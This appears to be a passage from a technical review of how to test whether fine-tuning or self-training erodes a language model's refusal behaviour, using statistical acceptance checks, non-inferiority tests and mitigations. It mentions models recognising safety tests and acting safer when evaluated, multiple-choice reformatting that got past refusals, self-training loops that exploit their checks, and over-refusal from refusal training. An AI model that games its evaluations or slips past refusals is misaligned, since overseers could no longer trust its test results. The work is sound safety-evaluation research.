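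| Model | Before | GSM8K | Science10k | BoolQ | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 17.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 5.2 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 35.8 |

Qwen3-4B seemed much safer after three kinds of benign fine-tuning and much less safe after fine-tuning on ARC. Qwen3-8B changed little except after ARC, when its rate rose by 29 points. Both models also became more accurate on ARC, so these results look like a serious silent safety loss.

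The answers suggested another explanation. Models trained on ARC had learnt to reply with a single letter, and many did so even when someone asked for help with a crime. For one Qwen3-4B checkpoint, the judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. The training had damaged the model's ability to answer in sentences, and the labels made this look like a loss of safety. The same problem could make a model look safer if the judge labelled its one-word answers as safe, so the low rate for Qwen3-4B after BoolQ may also be misleading.

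Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of the answers to safety prompts. They used GPT-2, a small, older language model, to calculate how unlikely each answer was as text. For an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, perplexity is

$$
\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\right)
$$

If GPT-2 gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Nonsense usually has a much higher perplexity because its tokens are improbable. Qwen3-4B checkpoints with higher perplexity also tended to have higher measured harmfulness.

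Perplexity is an imperfect test for useless answers, because a fluent paragraph on the wrong subject scores well and a short, sensible answer can score badly. A developer can use perplexity to choose which answers people should read, and give the judge a third label for incoherent or irrelevant answers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a limit of 5 per cent broken answers, which is a reasonable starting point for an acceptance check too.

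A candidate that answers every harmful request with "C" may still be unsafe, because it might choose a harmful option if the request were a multiple-choice question. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the format of the fine-tuning task. They cite experiments by Chen and colleagues (2026), in which turning harmful requests into forced multiple-choice questions systematically got past refusals.

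### How much results vary between runs

Two tests of the same model can give different results even with the same prompts and judge. At a temperature above 0, the model may refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. In one example from Fraser and colleagues, a model refused to write a racist message and criticised the user for requesting it, then wrote one when asked again.

Training adds further variation, because two runs with identical settings but different random seeds produce different models. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca with five seeds each and tested them on SORRY-Bench. Fine-tuning substantially raised harmful compliance in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama fulfilled between 73 and 82 per cent of the requests after four epochs on Dolly, depending on the seed.

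A developer can reduce this uncertainty with more training runs or with more answers per prompt. Let $S$ be the number of training runs, $n$ the number of prompts and $k$ the number of answers to each prompt. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance in the true rate between training runs, and $v$ the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model fulfils prompt $i$. For a fixed set of prompts, the variance of the average measured rate is

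$$
\operatorname{Var}=\frac{\sigma^2}{S}+\frac{v}{Snk}
$$

More answers per prompt reduce only the second term, while more training runs reduce both.

The extreme case gives a cautious estimate of the two terms. The highest and lowest of five values from a normal distribution differ by about 2.33 standard deviations on average, so a gap of 9 points suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. With one answer to each of 440 prompts and a rate near 78 per cent, random sampling could account for at most 2.0 points. Variances add, so differences between training runs account for at least $\sqrt{3.9^2-2.0^2}$, or about 3.3 points. The table uses these values to show how uncertain the measured average would be.

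| Training runs | Answers per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.9 points |
| 1 | 10 | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 1 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 5 | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 1 | 1.2 points |

Testing ten models from the same recipe once each helps a developer predict how safe the next one will be much more than testing one model ten times, which barely helps. These values come from an unusually variable case, but they aren't implausible. In the mathematics experiments by Heimann and Jacob, the standard deviation of the refusal rate across seeds reached 4.3 points with some versions of the loss, though it was lower with ordinary SFT.

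The decision about a single candidate is different, because the candidate is one fixed set of weights. A safer or less safe result from another seed would belong to another model. The developer doesn't need more training runs to measure this candidate, only enough answers per prompt. If the candidate and the reference checkpoint both fulfil a share $p$ of the requests, the number of answers needed to keep the standard error of the difference at or below $s$ is at most about

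$$
k=\frac{2p(1-p)}{ns^2}
$$

With 440 prompts, a rate of 5 per cent and a target of 0.5 points (a quarter of a 2-point tolerance), this gives 8.6 answers per prompt, so ten would be enough. The calculation covers only the randomness in the answers. How many different prompts to use, and how often the decision will be wrong, depend on the decision rule.

Repeated answers also show how well refusals protect against a persistent user. If a model fulfils a harmful request one time in ten, a user who asks ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The developer should also report the share of prompts that the model fulfilled at least once.

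A self-training loop repeats the same training recipe, so its developer has reason to run that recipe with about five random seeds before starting the loop. Each round's accept-or-reject decision then needs only one candidate, with ten answers per prompt. If the developer trains several candidates and picks the safest, that candidate needs a fresh test on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

Losses may also be smaller and harder to detect when a model trains on its own answers. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuned it on those answers. The resulting models were much less harmful than those trained on the original answers. After one epoch on its own Dolly answers, the model was slightly safer than before fine-tuning, but by the end of training it was slightly less safe. A developer who tested only once could easily mistake such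 a small loss for chance. Fraser and colleagues ran only one round of training on a fixed set of the model's own answers, so their experiment doesn't show how losses build up over repeated rounds.

### Models that recognise the test

A model might recognise a published test prompt, or the blunt style that many test prompts share, and refuse it more readily than it would refuse a real user. If the reference checkpoint and the candidate do this equally often, both scores may be too good, but comparing them could still be useful. The comparison is more misleading if training makes the candidate better at recognising tests, because the candidate could then look as safe as the reference checkpoint while being less safe with real users.

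Neither Fraser and colleagues nor Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested for this. The 2026 multiple-choice experiments are only indirect evidence, because they show that a model's refusals can depend on the form of a request but not that the model knew it was being tested.

To check for a loss of safety behaviour that the published harmful prompts don't reveal, a developer can rewrite some of them as real users might send them, with the usual system prompt, background details and earlier messages. Suppose the reference checkpoint fulfils 1 per cent of the published prompts and 3 per cent of the rewritten ones, while the candidate fulfils 1 per cent and 12 per cent. The candidate matches the reference on the published prompts but fulfils 9 percentage points more of the rewritten ones. It may have recognised the published prompts as a test, or it may have kept its refusals only for familiar wording.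 Either explanation would be a reason to reject it.

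## Deciding whether to accept the candidate

If the reference checkpoint fulfils 3 of 330 harmful requests and the candidate fulfils 8, the measured loss of 1.5 percentage points is within a tolerance of 2 points, but the true loss could be larger. The developer needs a decision rule that accounts for this uncertainty.

### Three decision rules

Let $d$ be the true loss, which is the candidate's harmful compliance rate minus the reference checkpoint's, and let $\hat d$ be the loss measured in the test. The standard error $\sigma$ is the typical size of the chance error in $\hat d$, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare three rules. In this notation, they are:

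| Rule | Accept the candidate if |
|---|---|
| Estimate within tolerance | $\hat d \le \varepsilon$ |
| No harm detected | $\hat d - z\sigma \le \varepsilon$ |
| Non-inferiority shown | $\hat d + z\sigma \le \varepsilon$ |

For an error probability of 5 per cent, $z$ is 1.645.

Under the first rule, the developer compares the measured loss with the tolerance without allowing for uncertainty in the measurement. Under the second, the developer accepts the candidate unless the data show that its loss exceeds the tolerance. Under the third, called the non-inferiority test, the developer accepts the candidate only if the data show that its loss is within the tolerance. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains, the null hypothesis of this test is that the candidate is unacceptably worse, and the developer keeps that assumption until the data contradict it.

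The last two rules differ only by a plus or minus sign, but they can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a candidate has a true loss of 0.20 (20 percentage points), the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. Under the no-harm-detected rule, the developer accepts the candidate if its measured loss is at most 0.214, which happens with probability 0.558. Under the non-inferiority test, the measured loss must be at most −0.114, meaning the candidate measures at least 11.4 percentage points safer than the reference, which happens with probability 0.00083. Under the first rule, the probability of acceptance is 0.067.

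Using fewer prompts makes the no-harm-detected rule easier to pass. With a quarter as many, the standard error would double and the probability of accepting this candidate would rise to 0.81. Under the non-inferiority test, the probability of accepting a candidate whose loss exceeds the tolerance stays below 5 per cent however few prompts are used, and a developer with too little data keeps the incumbent.

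### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

Both models answer the same prompts, so the developer can compare their answers in pairs. Let $b$ be the number of prompts that only the candidate fulfils, $c$ the number that only the reference checkpoint fulfils, and $n$ the total. Prompts on which both models comply or both refuse cancel out, which leaves

$$
\hat d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \sigma\approx\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}
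$$

Suppose the candidate fulfils the same 3 requests as the reference and 5 others, so $b=5$ and $c=0$. The standard error is 0.67 points, and the upper limit on the loss is $1.5+1.645\times0.67$, or about 2.6 points. The candidate fails the non-inferiority test, although it satisfies the other two rules. The formula is rough with so few differing answers, but 330 prompts are clearly too few to determine whether the loss is below 2 points. If the proportions stayed the same, bringing the upper limit down to 2 points would take about 1,720 prompts.

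If the developer had tested the two models on different prompts, the standard error would have been 1.0 points. Pairing helps more when the two models' answers are more alike. Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind the ten-language experiment) built a simulation in which the two models shared most of their variation, and pairing cut the variance about 200-fold.

If the developer collects ten answers to each prompt, they should compare the two models on the share of those ten that comply. Ten answers to each of 30 prompts count as 30 observations, not 300, because answers to the same prompt resemble one another. Pairing doesn't remove errors made by a judge that treats the two models' answers differently.

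Pairing can also reduce human labelling. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, points out that two models' average error can differ by at most the share of inputs on which their answers differ. If that share is below the tolerance, the developer can accept the candidate without labelling anything. Otherwise people need to label only a sample of the disagreements. In replayed tests of classifier updates, 56 per cent of the harmless updates needed no labels. The rest needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling a random sample.

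This method requires that the same answer always gets the same score, and Balachandran excludes open-ended answers scored by a judge. Two chat models seldom refuse in identical words, so the method doesn't apply to ordinary refusal tests. It could work for a safety test with fixed options, such as one where the model chooses whether to send a diagnosis to a doctor or an employer.

### Requiring every category to pass

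A developer who wants to protect every category of harm can run a separate non-inferiority test for each and accept the candidate only if it passes them all. This needs no statistical correction, even though running more tests usually raises the chance of a misleading result. A candidate that has lost too much safety behaviour in one category has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that category's test, and the other tests cannot raise its chance of being accepted.

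Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate that improved by 8 points in every category except one, where it lost 2.2 points against a tolerance of 2. Each category had 512 examples. The table gives the share of 20,000 trials in which each rule accepted this candidate.

| Rule | 1 category | 8 categories | 32 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate within tolerance | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No harm detected | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
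| Non-inferiority in every category | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The no-harm-detected rule got worse with more categories because it corrected for the number of tests. To limit false alarms across 32 tests, it made the threshold for detecting harm 32 times stricter in each, so the one real loss became harder to detect. The candidate's loss was only 0.2 points beyond the tolerance, so accepting the candidate would have done little extra harm. The simulation measures how often each rule fails near the limit, and all three would do better if the loss were larger.

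Although the extra categories don't increase the risk of accepting a bad candidate, they make it harder for a good one to pass. In a second simulation, the candidate was 1 point better than the incumbent in every category, and the tolerance was again 2 points. These are the shares of trials in which it passed every non-inferiority test:

| Examples per category | 1 category | 8 categories | 32 categories |
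|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 512 | 96.0% | 69.4% | 23.9% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 512 examples in each of 32 categories, the developer would reject a better model three times out of four. Dividing the error probability by 32, which the joint decision doesn't require, would have cut acceptance to almost zero. Acceptance rose to 95.7 per cent when all the categories shared the same chance variation. Categories may share some of this variation when a developer translates one set of prompts into several languages, because every language then has the same easy and hard requests.

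The same reasoning applies to the other protected behaviours, such as privacy and caution in agents, and can extend to the gain that makes the update worth having. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call an update acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. A developer could therefore require a demonstrated gain in mathematics and non-inferiority on every safety measure. If a gain in any one of several skills would be enough, the developer has to correct for the number of skills tested, because each is another opportunity for a chance gain.

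### How many prompts a decision needs

A candidate that fulfils none of the harmful test requests gives the simplest calculation. If its true harmful compliance rate is $p$, the probability that it refuses all $n$ requests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the upper limit on the rate:

$$
p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}
$$

| Requests, none fulfilled | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
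| 10 (one SORRY-Bench category) | 25.9% |
| 30 (one HEx-PHI category) | 9.5% |
| 149 | just under 2% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

A candidate that refuses all 30 malware requests in a test could thus still fulfil almost one such request in ten. The upper limit on the candidate's rate is also an upper limit on the increase from the reference checkpoint, whose rate can't be below zero. If the candidate fulfils one request in the test, an upper limit of 2 per cent requires 236 requests instead of 149, and a limit of 1 per cent requires 473 instead of 299.

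A developer shouldn't plan a test that only a perfect score can pass. A candidate with a true rate of 1 per cent, well inside a 2-point tolerance, would refuse all 149 requests only 22 per cent of the time. To give acceptable candidates a reasonable chance, the developer can estimate the number of prompts from

$$
n\approx\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,(q-d^2)}{(\varepsilon-d)^2}
$$

where $q$ is the share of prompts on which exactly one of the two models complies. The value $z_\alpha=1.645$ limits the probability of accepting a candidate at the edge of the tolerance to 5 per cent, and $z_\beta=0.842$ gives a candidate with true loss $d$ an 80 per cent chance of acceptance. For a tolerance of 2 points, the formula gives:

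| Share of prompts on which the models differ | No true loss | True loss of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 310 prompts | about 1,230 prompts |
| 5% | about 770 prompts | about 3,090 prompts |

These prompt counts apply to each test the candidate has to pass. With 11 categories and a 2-point tolerance for each, even the smallest count requires about 3,400 prompts in total, and the chance of passing all 11 tests would be lower than 80 per cent. A developer may therefore choose a tight tolerance for the overall rate and a looser one for each category, with extra prompts for the most dangerous categories.

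The formula relies on a normal approximation, which can be poor when few answers differ. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation. It holds for independent observations of any bounded score and any sample size, and it replaces $z\sigma$ in the non-inferiority test with

$$
\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}}
$$

This bound requires a very large sample. Zhang and colleagues used it to test updates to small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated each of the ten digits as a category, set the tolerance at 3 points, and had 35 to 37 test images per digit. With 36 images, the bound adds 40.8 points to the measured loss, so a candidate had to improve by about 38 points on every digit to pass. This was impossible where the incumbent was already more than 90 per cent accurate.

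In five of the ten runs, further training covered all the digits and raised average accuracy from 94.8 to 95.9 per cent. The proposed candidates, which mixed the old and new weights, averaged at least 95.4 per cent. The check kept the incumbent in all ten runs, so it accepted no bad updates, but it could not have accepted a good one. Reducing the added margin to 3 points would have required about 6,658 images per digit, and reducing it to 2 points would have required about 15,000. When the scores are yes-or-no labels, a test designed for such data can work with far fewer images.

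### Several candidates, or a repaired one

A developer who tests many candidates does need to correct for the number tested, because only one has to pass. Zhang and colleagues simulated sets of candidates that had all lost slightly too much, 2.05 points against a tolerance of 2. When the developer tested 100 of them on 2,048 observations each and accepted any that passed at the 5 per cent level, it released a harmful candidate in 97.5 per cent of trials. Dividing the error probability by the number of candidates, so that each had to pass at the 0.05 per cent level, reduced this to 3.0 per cent.

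The developer can avoid such a strict test in two ways. The first is to fix the order of the candidates in advance, test each at the full 5 per cent level, and stop at the first failure. The second is to choose the most promising candidate using one set of prompts, then test only that candidate on a second set. The second option suits self-training well because the developer can search as widely as necessary before the final test.

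*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured what happens without such precautions. Agents based on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters repeatedly edited their own instructions and kept any edit that raised their score on the same 40 problems. In one set of runs, only one available edit brought a large gain, and 30 to 42 per cent of the edits the agents kept brought no improvement on 120 separate problems. In other runs, no available edit brought a real gain, but the agents still kept 13 to 21 edits per run.

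PACE replaces this rule with a test that works like a series of bets. The stake starts at 1, and the test counts only the problems that exactly one version solves. The stake grows by half each time the new version solves such a problem and shrinks by half each time the old one does. The agent keeps the edit once the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins for the new version. If the edit brings no improvement, the stake has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, so the developer can check the stake after every problem and stop early. The 5 per cent limit applies to each edit separately, not to the whole run.

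PACE tests for a gain, but a developer could adapt the betting method to non-inferiority. For each prompt $i$, let $x_i$ be 1 if only the candidate complies, −1 if only the reference does, and 0 otherwise. The developer multiplies the stake by

$$
1+\lambda(\varepsilon-x_i)
$$

If the true loss equals or exceeds the tolerance, the stake doesn't grow on average. With $\lambda=0.5$ and a 2-point tolerance, each prompt on which the models agree multiplies the stake by 1.01, and each new harmful answer multiplies it by 0.51. A candidate with no new harmful answers would pass after 302 prompts, and each new harmful answer would raise that number by about 68. This version works only if the developer draws the prompts at random, and ZayxShawn did not test it.

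A repaired candidate also counts as a new attempt. A developer who has seen which prompts the model failed may fix only those answers and leave similar requests unprotected. The second test therefore needs new prompts, or a plan for repeated testing made before the first result. Adding prompts to a failed test until it passes is invalid for the same reason, and *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) warns against this for tests with a fixed sample size.

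### Losses that add up over rounds

A check that works for one update can fail in a self-training loop because small losses add up. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, refusal fell by 15 to 20 points over the first 200 steps. If each round lasted 20 steps, the average loss would be 1.5 to 2 points per round. A developer who compared each candidate with the previous version and allowed a loss of 2 points could accept all ten candidates. This is an inference from the figures, since Liu and colleagues applied no acceptance check.

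Let $h_t$ be the share of harmful requests that version $t$ fails to refuse. The developer checks that

$$
h_t-h_{t-1}\le\varepsilon
$$

in every round, but over $T$ rounds this allows

$$
h_T-h_0\le T\varepsilon
$$

A tolerance of 2 points per round permits a total loss of 20 points over ten rounds. More test data would not prevent this, because a true loss of 1.5 points in a round is within the tolerance, and a more precise test would accept it more reliably.

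Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one approved, approved drugs can gradually get worse. Feng and colleagues simulated the same effect in medical classifiers. Each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with a tolerance of 5 points. When each update only had to be within that tolerance of the last approved version, sensitivity (the share of ill patients that the classifier identifies) fell from 0.788 to 0.715 over 200 time points. It stayed at 0.779 when updates were compared with the original instead.

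In a self-training loop, the developer should likewise compare every candidate with a fixed reference checkpoint and set one total tolerance for the whole series:

$$
h_t-h_0\le\varepsilon_{\text{total}}\quad\text{for every accepted version }t
$$

If each round loses 1.5 points and the total tolerance is 2, the first candidate could pass, but the second would be 3 points worse than the reference and should fail. The total loss would then stay at 1.5 points. The loop might also stop, because only half a point of tolerance would remain and the developer would need thousands of prompts to show that another candidate stayed within it.

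Comparing every candidate with the same fixed reference doesn't protect improvements made after that reference. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the classifiers improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. When updates were compared with the weak original, later versions could lose much of what had been gained, and sensitivity ended at 0.749. Under a stricter policy that compared each update with every version approved so far, it ended at 0.799. If a safety-trained model becomes safer during self-training, a developer who wants to keep that improvement can add the safest accepted version as a second reference. This requires no correction for multiple testing, because the candidate has to pass both comparisons.

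The error probability needs a limit for the whole series as well. With a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accepting an unsafe candidate in each of ten independent tests, the chance of at least one such mistake could reach 40 per cent. Wu and colleagues set a total error probability $\delta$ and divide it among the tests. For ten planned rounds and a total of 5 per cent, each test gets 0.5 per cent. If nobody knows how many rounds there will be, test $k$ can get

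$$
\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}
$$

These shares never add up to more than $\delta$. A test uses up its share even if it fails or the developer interrupts it. The table shows how many harmful requests a candidate would have to refuse without exception to keep the upper limit on its compliance rate below 2 per cent.

| Test | Error probability | Requests, none fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| A single update | 5% | 149 |
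| Each of ten planned rounds | 0.5% | 263 |
| Round 10 of an open-ended series | 0.045% | 381 |
| Round 100 of an open-ended series | 0.0005% | 605 |

The evidence needed to accept each update keeps increasing, though slowly. Feng and colleagues call the point where too little error probability remains for almost any update to pass "alpha-death". They avoid it by limiting errors over a moving window of rounds, which gives up the guarantee for the whole series. The method in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), which also allots a shrinking share of the allowed error probability to each change, may reject changes indefinitely. The paper does not claim to have proved the whole system safe when the component that proposes changes can learn to exploit weaknesses in the test.

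That danger is one reason to renew the test prompts. Each decision to accept or reject a candidate reveals something about the prompts, and the developer may adjust the training recipe in response. The developer can keep a large private pool of prompts and draw a new random sample from it once each candidate is final. Wu and colleagues show that this remains valid even when some prompts come up more than once, but the result then applies only to the pool, so the developer still has to add new prompts over time to learn how the model handles other requests. The self-training loop also must not be able to change the judge, the prompts or the record of how much of the allowed error probability has been used.

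### BRIDGE and the test for a real gain

A developer who accepts an update with no real benefit risks safety without gaining anything. The most recent proposal for screening out such updates is *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, preprint, October 2026), which describes an acceptance gate, a program that accepts or rejects a proposed update. It addresses the overestimated gains that arise when a developer uses the same data to select the best of many versions and to measure its improvement.

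BRIDGE divides the labelled data into three parts. It selects a version using two parts, measures that version's gain on the third, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It then resamples the combined results 20,000 times and accepts the update only if the 5th percentile of the gain is above 0.005, which is half a percentage point on most of the measures used.

Sunaryono compared BRIDGE with accepting every update that scored higher on the validation data, using 76 real datasets or clinical tasks and 1,400 synthetic ones. Under the simple rule, 12.5 to 25.6 per cent of accepted updates, depending on the collection, were false improvements that brought no gain on held-out data. With BRIDGE, the share was 0 to 1.7 per cent. False improvements made up 38 to 64 per cent of updates accepted for a validation gain of half a point or less, but at most 4 per cent of those accepted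 for a gain above 2 points.

These results support separating selection from testing, but BRIDGE isn't a safety check, because it only tests for a gain on one measure. An update that improves mathematics but weakens refusal would pass. All the experiments used classifiers for tabular data, not language models. The paper's formal limit on false improvements applies to the average over many independent tasks, not to one company's next update. The 5th percentile is only a score for making the decision, because the resampling doesn't repeat the selection step and the final version may differ from those tested.

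Keeping some data aside for the final test worked about as well as BRIDGE at preventing false improvements, which occurred at a rate of 0 to 3.2 per cent. However, BRIDGE used the labelled data more fully and accepted 1.1 to 1.9 times as many updates. A developer with few mathematics problems could use the same idea to choose between candidates, but would still need a separate non-inferiority test for each safety measure.

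### Who sets the tolerance

Statistics can't determine how much safety a developer may give up. One way to judge a tolerance is to estimate how many more harmful answers it would allow. If a service receives 100,000 harmful requests a month and they resemble the test prompts, a loss of 2 percentage points means 2,000 more harmful answers a month. That might be tolerable for mild insults but unacceptable for help with weapons. Zhang and colleagues advise basing the tolerance on what a loss would mean in use, not on how uncertain the results are for a candidate someone hopes to release.

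The team that trained the candidate benefits from a generous tolerance, so someone responsible for the model's safety in use should make the decision. Feng and colleagues examined a US Food and Drug Administration proposal for medical software, under which a manufacturer describes in advance how it will check future changes. Once the regulator has approved the procedure, the manufacturer can follow it without a new review for each change. Similarly, a company could have its safety staff or an outside body approve the tolerances, test size and number of rounds before self-training begins.

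The tolerance can't be zero in practice, because the developer would then need data showing that the candidate is safer than the reference, and a candidate that is exactly as safe would fail at least 95 per cent of the time. Halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed for a candidate with no true loss. If the developer can't run that many prompts, it is better to keep the incumbent more often, since loosening the tolerance to reduce the number of prompts would defeat its purpose.

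Strict rules reject some good updates. Among updates with a worthwhile gain, BRIDGE kept only 34 to 80 per cent of those the simple rule accepted. When Feng and colleagues simulated a series of large, real improvements, their strict policy averaged a sensitivity of 0.753, compared with 0.771 for a policy that only required each update to match the last approved version. Both policies ended with almost the same model, so the strict one mainly delayed the improvements.

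In self-training, the delay from wrongly rejecting a candidate often does less harm than wrongly accepting one. After a rejection, the incumbent stays in service and the developer can try again, whereas an accepted candidate generates the training data for the next round. The balance changes if the update also fixes a known danger, because keeping the incumbent leaves users exposed to it. Before training starts, the developer can calculate how often a candidate with no safety loss would pass the whole check. If such a candidate would pass only one time in five, the developer will usually end up keeping the incumbent, and needs more prompts before running the check.

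## What to do when the candidate fails

When a candidate fails the acceptance check, the developer keeps the incumbent in service and looks for the cause. The developer then either changes the training and runs the round again or repairs the candidate. Both produce a new model, which has to go through the whole check.

### Keeping the incumbent

A developer who rejects a candidate and keeps the incumbent should also discard the material the candidate produced. In a self-training loop, the candidate may already have written problems or solutions for the next round, and an agent may have saved notes or built tools. This material could carry part of the rejected change into the next model.

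### Finding the cause

A candidate can fail the check without having lost safety. If the measured loss is within the tolerance but its upper limit is not, the test may have been too small, and the developer can plan a larger one with new prompts. If many of the answers are nonsense, the training has damaged the model's ability to answer at all, and teaching it more refusals would not fix that.

If the loss is real, the developer can test the checkpoints saved during the round to see when the loss began. An earlier checkpoint may be safe enough to use, but probably only a very early one. In the self-training runs by Liu and colleagues, most of the loss came in the first 200 of 500 steps.

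The developer can then repeat the round with one change at a time. A lower learning rate is a good first change because it needs no new data. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, better settings cut the harmful compliance rate from about 16 to 5 per cent. For self-distillation, the developer can freeze the teacher, since the models that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained became unsafe only when the teacher changed too. These trials need a separate set of harmful prompts so that the prompts for the final decision stay unused.

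### Adding safety examples to the training data

The most direct change is to add refusals to the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this in 2023 when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Without safety examples, fine-tuning raised the harmful compliance rate from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. Adding 250 to 1,000 safety examples lowered it to about 20 to 22 per cent, which removed less than half of the increase.

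Even 1,000 safety examples made up only about 2 per cent of the mixture, because Alpaca has about 50,000 examples. A larger share might have worked better, but quadrupling their number made little difference within this range. A developer with a tolerance of 2 points would have rejected all of these models.

The content of the examples matters as well as their number. Plain refusals are the safer choice, because careful discussions of sensitive subjects made models less safe in the ten-language experiment by Zhang and colleagues. But refusals can also teach a model to refuse too much. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues on agents that learn from their own experience, in which adding experiences of refusing reduced the agents' loss of safety but caused over-refusal.

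In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the developer also needs a judge to score the safety of answers to harmful prompts, so the acceptance check must use a different judge.

### LoRA and flatter training

LoRA protected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well when it was fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, but much less when it was fine-tuned on 5,000. The harmful compliance rate was 2.4 per cent after the smaller run and 44.8 per cent after the larger one. Guo and colleagues trained for five epochs with a batch size of 32, so the smaller run made about 20 weight updates and the larger one about 785.

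The protection weakens with more data, which is a particular concern in self-training. Ten rounds of 500 examples add up to the same amount of data as one run of 5,000, and merging the LoRA matrices into the model after each round keeps the changes from earlier rounds. None of these experiments tested such a series, so a developer can't assume that starting each round with fresh LoRA matrices undoes the damage.

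ASAM, the training method that avoids sharp regions, protected the released Qwen2.5 after 100 examples but not after 5,000. It did better on models that had first been trained on 10,000 extra refusals. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, the rate for that version of Qwen was 34.2 per cent with ASAM and 57.6 per cent with ordinary training of all the weights. For Llama, the rates were 49.4 and 67.6 per cent.

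Both models had started with a harmful compliance rate of 0 per cent, however, so ASAM only made a severe loss of safety smaller. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, still fell from 63.1 to 35.8 per cent. LoRA did better on both measures. With LoRA, the same version of Llama had a harmful compliance rate of 31.2 per cent, which was still far too high to accept, and its MMLU score barely changed.

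### Adaptive regularisation

A penalty for drifting from the original model can limit damage, but a strong penalty also slows learning. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, try to avoid this trade-off by changing the strength of the penalty during training. (They are not the team that studied privacy collapse.) For each batch, a program produces a risk score $s_t$ between 0 and 1, which sets the weights of the two parts of the loss:

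$$
L_t=(1-\beta_t)\,L_{\text{task}}+\beta_t\,L_{\text{KL}},\qquad \beta_t=0.1+0.8\,s_t
$$

The first part rewards fitting the training answers, and the second penalises distance from the original model's token probabilities. When the risk score is 0, the first part has a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1. When the score is 1, the weights are reversed.

The risk score can come from either a simple classifier or a judge model. The classifier uses the original model's activations on the prompt, before the model has written anything. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, scores answers from both the original model and the one in training.

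The paper's most striking results come from training on deliberately harmful data. After 20 epochs on 300 harmful examples, five models fulfilled about 97 per cent of harmful requests with ordinary SFT and 2 to 9 per cent with adaptive regularisation. The results after training on GSM8K are more relevant to benign fine-tuning. The table gives harmful compliance rates on 300 HEx-PHI requests and includes the first-token penalty that Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed in 2024. The starting rates come from a separate experiment in the same paper.

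| Model | Before | Ordinary SFT | First-token penalty | Adaptive regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 29.0% | 22.3% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 12.3% | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0% | 10.7% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 14.3% | 12.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% | 14.0% | 20.0% | 13.3% |

Adaptive regularisation gave the lowest rate of the three training methods for every model, but it was often only slightly lower than the rate for the fixed penalty on the first tokens. By these estimates, only Llama-3.2-3B would stay within a tolerance of 2 points. Adaptive regularisation may help less with mathematics because mathematics problems look harmless, so the risk score stays low and the penalty stays weak even while the benign data are weakening refusal. The penalty also applies only to the training prompts, which here include no harmful requests.

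Ordinary SFT on GSM8K also made four of the five models in these runs worse at GSM8K itself. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 89.2 to 74.1 per cent, and adaptive regularisation raised that only to 78.5 per cent. A developer would have rejected most of these candidates on their GSM8K scores alone, so the runs are a poor guide to training that works.

The version with the classifier takes no longer than ordinary SFT, and the version with the judge takes 17.5 per cent longer. Both roughly double the peak memory unless the developer calculates the original model's token scores in advance and stores them. By the paper's estimate, the scores for 300 examples of 2,048 tokens each take up about 74 gigabytes. At the same length, the scores for the 3,100 solutions in the invented self-training round would take up about 765 gigabytes, and the developer would have to calculate and store new scores whenever the model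 wrote new data.

The choice of judge also matters for the retest. The paper names GPT-4 as the judge of the final answers in one place and gpt-oss-20b in another. If gpt-oss-20b both guides the training and scores the result, the model may have learnt to satisfy that judge.

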